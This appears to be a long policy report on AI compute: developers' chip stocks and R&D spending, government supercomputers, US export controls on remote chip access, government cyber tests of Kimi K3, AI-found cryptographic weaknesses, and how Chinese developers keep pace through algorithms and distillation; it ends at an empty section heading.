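The estimates for the end of 2025 are already far out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each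 by the end of 2026. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, each would have 4.5 to 5.5 million H100-equivalents, or more with newer chips.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were left for SpaceX's own AI division. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. An outsider can therefore count the chips at a site correctly and still assign them to the wrong developer.

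Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the chips, had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That was 118 percent more than a year earlier, and all of them except Microsoft now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire stock of computing power nine months earlier.

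The world's computing power rose 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold, according to a new index that also accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak computing power but about 73 percent of its capacity for such tasks. H100-equivalents, which measure peak computing power, therefore understate how many customers a fleet of new chips can serve. The index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI tested it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, one Blackwell system reached only about half of the predicted speed.

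### Experiments, final runs and customers

Developers spend most of their research compute on work the public never sees. Before the final training run, which produces the model they release, researchers test ideas on models of several sizes, generate synthetic data and train models they later abandon. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of this compute went to final runs at three companies.

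| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |

Z.ai and MiniMax published their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They don't publish the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu calculated it:

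cost = FLOP / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. With utilisation between 15 and 35 percent and prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour, the cost could be from $12 million to $56 million, so the shares in the table are rough.

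These percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the actual FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 percent. The pattern is still fairly convincing, because OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either Chinese company and also put most of its research compute into work other than final runs.

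The other large share of the chips goes to inference, the work of running a finished model to answer customers' requests, which used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Research took a larger share in 2024 than in 2025, roughly $5 billion of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute. If final runs took a tenth of research compute in 2025 as well, they used only about 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute. At Anthropic, research took about two thirds of compute spending in the first half of 2026, if the company's own use of its models is included.

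Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that customer demand had grown faster than developers could add chips, even though each unit of compute had become cheaper to provide. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent if the price covers only the chips, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. A developer short of chips has to choose between turning customers away and giving its researchers less compute. Researchers are also using more compute for work other than training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

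### Why the whole stock matters more than one run

The size of a single training run is a poor measure of what a developer can do. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest released model at the time, on 16,000 H100s, in a run about twice the size of GPT-4's. That was about 2 percent of the more than 700,000 H100-equivalents Meta owned at the end of the year. In 2025 it trained a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000 H100s, although it had built a cluster of 100,000.

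Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed. Each run takes about 3.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 H100s has to use all of them for 39 days, while a developer with a million uses the equivalent of four days of its total capacity. The two models may perform similarly at release, but the second developer can test about ten times as many ideas during the year, or test them at the larger scale where some algorithms show their full advantage. It can also generate more training data and give its customers longer answers. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

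A developer's total stock of compute better predicts whether it will find new methods than whether it will have a good model a few months later. Once a leading developer has shown what works, others can skip many of the failed experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies that were catching up to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

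The amount of compute a developer has doesn't determine its rank among the leaders either. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet in November 2026 one of its models set the record on the Capabilities Index. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic and was still trying to catch up in capability. With only five developers, and estimates as uncertain as the one for DeepMind, nobody can properly test how closely compute and capability are related among the leaders.

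To count toward a developer's total, chips must also be ones that the developer can redirect. Epoch AI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. OpenAI has earned nothing from that service since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and it can't move those chips to research. A developer that rents its chips directly can move some from serving customers to research, but it then loses revenue that would pay for more chips.

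## What can governments do with these inputs?

In 2019 the world's most powerful AI computer was Summit, a US government machine with about 28,000 chips at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and was more than 50 times as fast. Governments now own a small part of the world's AI compute and depend on companies for most of the algorithms. They also have some data that no company can get. Governments can restrict what companies buy and sell, which gives a few of them more influence over AI than their own computers do.

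### Public supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and 2025. Each system stood on one campus, used chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system when it started. Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40 to about 80 percent, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of all such systems. Governments announce their machines more readily than companies do, so the true public share is probably smaller.

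The largest public system they found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had 22 percent of Colossus's performance and cost about $600 million, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. The fastest company systems improved 2.7-fold a year and the fastest public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. In August 2026 Colossus 2 had over a million H100-equivalents, about 25 times as many as El Capitan.

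Public machines are still fast enough to train a large model. The table shows how long some of them would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent of their peak speed, if they did nothing else.

| System | Owner or host | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | About 5,400 | 710 |
| JUPITER | Jülich research centre, Germany | About 24,000 | 160 |
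| El Capitan | US Energy Department | About 44,000 | 88 |
| Solstice (announced in 2025) | US Energy Department | About 250,000 | 15 |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2 |

However, El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and the European systems serve many research projects at once. If the final training run used a tenth of the research compute, as it roughly did at OpenAI in 2024, El Capitan would need almost two and a half years to run both the experiments and the final training for one model of this size.

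### National programmes

The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started with an executive order in November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. A month before the order, the department announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000.

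The chip maker AMD and its partners agreed to supply the hardware and capital for two more machines at Oak Ridge, while the department hosts the machines and both sides share the computing time. By the end of 2025, 24 organisations had signed agreements to work on Genesis, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mission therefore gives the government more compute than it could easily buy alone, but much of the software will probably come from the companies.

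European governments pool their money through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which paid for half of the JUPITER supercomputer. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in July 2025 and plans to increase its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have the computing power of about 110,000 H100 chips, less than a tenth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

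Public and private compute are hard to separate in China. Under its 2022 plan, "East Data, West Computing", the central government steers new data centres towards eight national hubs, one of which includes Huawei's campus at Horinger. State-owned telephone companies run large clusters of AI chips and rent them out. Pilz and colleagues found Chinese systems totalling 110,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, compared with 850,000 in the United States and 50,000 in the European Union. But Chinese owners stopped reporting to Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, probably to avoid American sanctions.

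A government can also rent chips from cloud companies, so the machines it owns are a lower limit on the compute it can use. Renting does not avoid the shortage, because the same companies also sell to the leading developers.

### Data that only states hold

Governments have tax and health records, intercepted messages, spy satellite images and measurements from nuclear tests. Most of this data lacks the labels a program would need to learn to recognize, for example, a missile launcher.

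The best-documented American example is Sequoia, a data-labelling contract from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services. When NGA (2024) asked companies to bid, it called Sequoia its largest data-labelling effort to date. According to NGA's *Contract Announcements*, Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up, won it in September 2025. The agency can order work as it needs it, up to $708.3 million. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the contract has a base period of three years and an option for four more.

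The labels are for computer vision, as AlexNet's were. Labellers mark objects in satellite or airborne images and identify their type. Breaking Defense reports that the trained models are meant to find targets of interest, mainly for Maven, a military programme that applies AI to surveillance imagery. Sequoia's labellers have to distinguish similar vehicles seen from above, and anyone who works with classified images needs a security clearance, so the agency can't use the cheap online labour that helped build ImageNet.

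Even if the agency spends the full amount, Sequoia will cost about $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in one year. Sequoia gives the US government an advantage in reading images that nobody else has, but it does little for general abilities such as coding or reasoning.

Governments also get labelled data from the companies that supply AI developers. Scale AI built the US government's AI testing centre a set of 600 chemistry questions, called DualChem, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

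### Why governments buy their models

Universities and public laboratories used to build many of the leading AI systems. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023. Compute and pay are two reasons for this. Most US civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year. A specialist who grades AI answers at $150 an hour could earn $300,000 for a full year's work, and developers pay their own researchers far more.

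The US military and intelligence agencies use commercial models, which exposes them to disputes with the companies. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only company whose AI the Pentagon could use on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its technology. When the two sides failed to agree, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government rarely gives to an American firm.

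The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government systems, had a similar problem. Its red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a programme for selected security researchers. In June, Defense One (2026) wrote that they had reportedly lost access. By August the NSA was trying to adopt AI faster. Kosiba, a senior official, told Defense One (2026) that people would always have to check that the models' output and use complied with the law.

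The government can influence the companies in return. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

### Controlling other countries' compute

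Export controls are the strongest tool a government has over another country's inputs. They suit chips because chips are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and the United States and its allies supply the technology those companies need. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and China has also struggled to get the machines to make its own.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended its licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS left a gap by not saying whether this covered renting out computing time on the chips. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

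In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, and began to review sales case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026), the conditions included enough supply in the United States, independent testing there and checks on remote access. But in May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, including those companies' operations in other countries.

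The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. The restricted companies are those with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP):

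TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and a TPP of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. At 30 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in 16 days but would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute from one data centre for small experiments, but far too little to train a leading model.

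The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected centres. Those chips would be useful for experiments and for serving customers, but hard to combine into one large training run. Data centre operators are expected to find out who owns their customers. If a customer refuses to answer, that is a warning sign the supplier has to resolve.

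The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator must get permission if it starts using chips it already has to sell access that the rule restricts. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and that the rule applies to training a model on a restricted company's behalf. BIS exempted systems that recommend products and posts. It now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips' use.

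The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That support suggests that officials thought they needed a new law. BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered renting.

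Export controls also do little to restrict labelled data and algorithms. American data vendors still sell to Chinese developers, and researchers everywhere can read published algorithms.

### What government testers learn

Export controls require officials to know where chips are, but governments have limited information about that. Pilz and colleagues suggest making companies report the size of their largest systems. In 2023, the Biden administration ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

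Governments learn more about finished models by testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release, FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The American body has since changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

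In July 2026 the two institutes tested how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. The report by CAISI (2026) describes two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers that a model has to attack in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

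| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (earlier Chinese model) | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | 24 percent | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

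Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on these tests but clearly behind the best American ones. The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3 was tested with its safeguards on.

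Earlier that month, UK AISI had reported that open-weight models were closing the gap with closed ones in cyber skills, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. A government can learn from such results what a model can do, but very little about the chips, data or methods behind it.

The American institute is also very small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Developers can limit what outside testers see, so governments depend on their cooperation as well as their own staff.

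### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a given number. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

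More serious discoveries stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some encryption systems, and urged organisations to move to newer, "post-quantum" standards. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that the NSA also said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reported that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

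The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

On 5 December the two companies released a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause and argued that stopping legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

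A day later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Google had also told the government of progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that officials feared China might steal the cryptography work.

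In all the public accounts, the companies informed the NSA, even though codebreaking is one of the agency's main jobs and it employs many of the world's best specialists. The US government can apparently find out about secret work at American companies and sometimes slow it down, but it relies on those companies to report what they find, and it has no such arrangement with Chinese developers.

### Could a secret state programme be ahead?

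Governments have kept technical leads secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA, four years before American academics found it independently. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. The NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, well over a decade before academics published it around 1990. VandeHei notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified.

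Unlike those discoveries, which needed a few excellent mathematicians and very little equipment, a leading AI model needs a great deal of equipment. To match SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, a secret programme would have needed 640,000 H100-equivalents. They would have drawn about 680 megawatts, at the 1.06 kilowatts each estimated for OpenAI, and cost about $22 billion, at the $35,000 per chip implied by the cost of Colossus. Newer chips would be cheaper for the same performance, but even half that sum would be hard to hide in the main US intelligence budget, which totalled $76.5 billion for all agencies in 2024.

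A smaller programme would be much easier to hide. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 106 megawatts and 0.5 percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's satellite database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and plausible estimates of DeepMind's compute alone span a range 15 times the size of this programme. The programme could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days, so a government could have trained a large model without outsiders noticing the chips. But it would have had much less compute than the leading companies for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

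The staff would also be hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. A modern programme would need hundreds of experienced AI researchers, and their colleagues would notice if that many left for government work.

The behaviour of American agencies in 2026 also suggests that they have no better general model of their own. The Pentagon relied on one company for classified work, and the NSA reportedly asked companies to slow research in its own speciality. The possibility that the agencies were hiding a lead is weak evidence for a secret programme, because it would fit almost any behaviour.

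A secret lead in a narrow field is much more plausible. An agency could take an open-weight model, or a commercial one installed on its classified network, and train it further on classified images, intercepted messages or records of past hacking operations. Post-training can take far less compute than pre-training, as it did for InstructGPT, so the project might need only a few thousand chips. Outsiders would have almost no chance of finding it in sales records or satellite images.

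## How do developers with far less compute stay only months behind?

The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Yet Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese developers may have found better algorithms, learned quickly from American research, or trained their models on the outputs of American ones. How much each contributed matters to officials in Washington, because they can restrict access to American models more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading.

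### Counting the months

People who call a model "six months behind" usually mean that the best model of six months ago was about as good. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model, is harder to estimate because it requires forecasting the follower's compute and talent.

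Capability rises in jumps as new models are released, so even the backward-looking gap is uneven. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on the Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. The best American model when Kimi K2.6 came out scored 157.7, and three days later OpenAI released one that scored 159.4, which widened the gap in points by more than a quarter.

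In the same data, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. That gap can look larger in points than in months, because 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Government testers have reached similar figures. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that joint American and British tests of Kimi K3 put it about six months behind in cyber skills. These estimates all compare released models. A ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the American lead because American developers often keep their best models to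 themselves for a while.

### The lead that compute alone should give

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had only their own compute to rely on. ChinaTalk reports its answer as about 13 months. The calculation depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a follower always has one sixteenth of the leader's effective compute, its position today is the same as the leader's when the leader had one sixteenth of what it has now. So:

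lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

For a ratio of 16 to give a lead of 13 months, effective compute has to grow about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the standard estimate of software progress in pre-training is about threefold a year, so effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year. The institute's figure therefore fits the slower measurements of software progress. The table shows what happens if software progress is faster and compute still grows fourfold a year.

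| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Lead from 5 times the compute | Lead from 10 times | Lead from 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 times | 8 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 24 times | 6 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 40 times | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |

Anson Ho's best guess for software progress across all of training was tenfold a year. If that is right, having 16 times the compute gives a lead of only nine months, and Chinese developers would need to have gained just two months from other sources to be seven months behind.

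Two Chinese models provide a rough check on these rates. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) used almost the same training compute, 4.0 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates. The index rose from 139.3 to 145.1 between them, or about 7 points a year. Since compute barely changed, better software and data must account for the rise. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year with growing compute, so compute and software seem to have contributed about equally. If compute grew four- or fivefold a year, effective compute grew 16- to 25-fold a year, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 10 to 12 months. This check relies on only two models from different developers, and each score could be off by about two points.

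The ratio of 16 is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to the two countries' total compute, while ChinaTalk applies it to their top developers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a fivefold American advantage and a Chinese lag of only three to six months. It notes that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. If the true ratio between the top developers is five, compute alone explains a gap of five to eight months.

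In its second step, the Institute for Progress estimated that training on American models' outputs recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At the same growth rate, 6.5 months equals having four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, saying the gap could almost double without this data.

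### Inventing better methods

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho examined three ways a developer with a tenth of a larger rival's compute could keep up. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

A shortage of chips pushes researchers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when answering, and GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. A smaller developer may also take more risks, since it loses less when a training run fails.

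Ho still expects the larger developers to make more discoveries, because they can run more and bigger experiments. OpenAI and Google produced the transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning models between them. Larger developers also pay better, with Ho estimating that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The gap is still around two to one after adjusting for living costs.

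Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, is also sceptical that talent gives China an advantage. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

Qian doubts two other supposed advantages, China's data and its electricity. Chinese-language pages make up only about 1.1 percent of the web, and Chinese companies rarely share data from their closed platforms, so developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same text. China's electricity can power less efficient chips, but it can't make up for the country's lack of advanced chips and memory.

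### Borrowing ideas

Ideas spread between developers as researchers change jobs, talk to one another and read papers. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having little public information about how it worked. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

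ChinaTalk calls the benefits of following the leading developers "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. One benefit is that followers can buy American training data months after its first customers, at a much lower price.

According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one source said that DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Before the launch, the company had looked at nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT persuaded its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were the better bet. No measure of compute or software efficiency includes the help a developer gets from seeing a competitor's approach work.

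Ho doubts that borrowed ideas make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a developer that knew exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. Z.ai and MiniMax still spent most of their research compute on experiments, which they could have skipped had they already known what would work. Larger developers can also borrow from smaller ones, especially from Chinese companies that publish their methods and weights.

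### Learning from a stronger model

The third route is distillation. In the original version of the technique, from 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all those probabilities, so competitors instead collect a stronger model's answers to questions and train their own model to predict those answers token by token. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains the difference in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and considers "synthetic data" a better name for the modern practice.

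Developers can also use a stronger model to invent tasks, clean up training text and grade their own model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Developers everywhere use their own models in the same way.

Distillation saves so much compute because reinforcement learning is wasteful. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it has to write about 10 million tokens to get one success to learn from. If a stronger model supplies a correct solution, the weaker one can learn from just those 10,000 tokens. The saving matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55 percent by late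 2026.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen models

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers written by R1 and published their scores. Ho compared them on AIME, a school mathematics contest; MATH, a collection of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. The sizes count active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

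| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

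The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME. On GPQA it scores not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, scores 9 points lower than R1 on GPQA. Those questions require a lot of scientific knowledge, which a model gets mainly from pre-training, and R1 can store more of it because it has 671 billion parameters in total.

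The compute saved varies just as much. Ho found that distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. A developer can save a lot of compute if it wants a model to do well on one kind of problem, but less if it wants the model to do well across all skills.

Ho looked for broader evidence and found little. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but its developers used other improvements as well as distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests of factual knowledge. Ho concluded that distillation probably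 makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure, fourfold, but ChinaTalk says that this estimate also relied on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. The two estimates are therefore not independent. The experiments also used the teacher model's full written reasoning, which American companies now hide for their own models.

### What American companies allege

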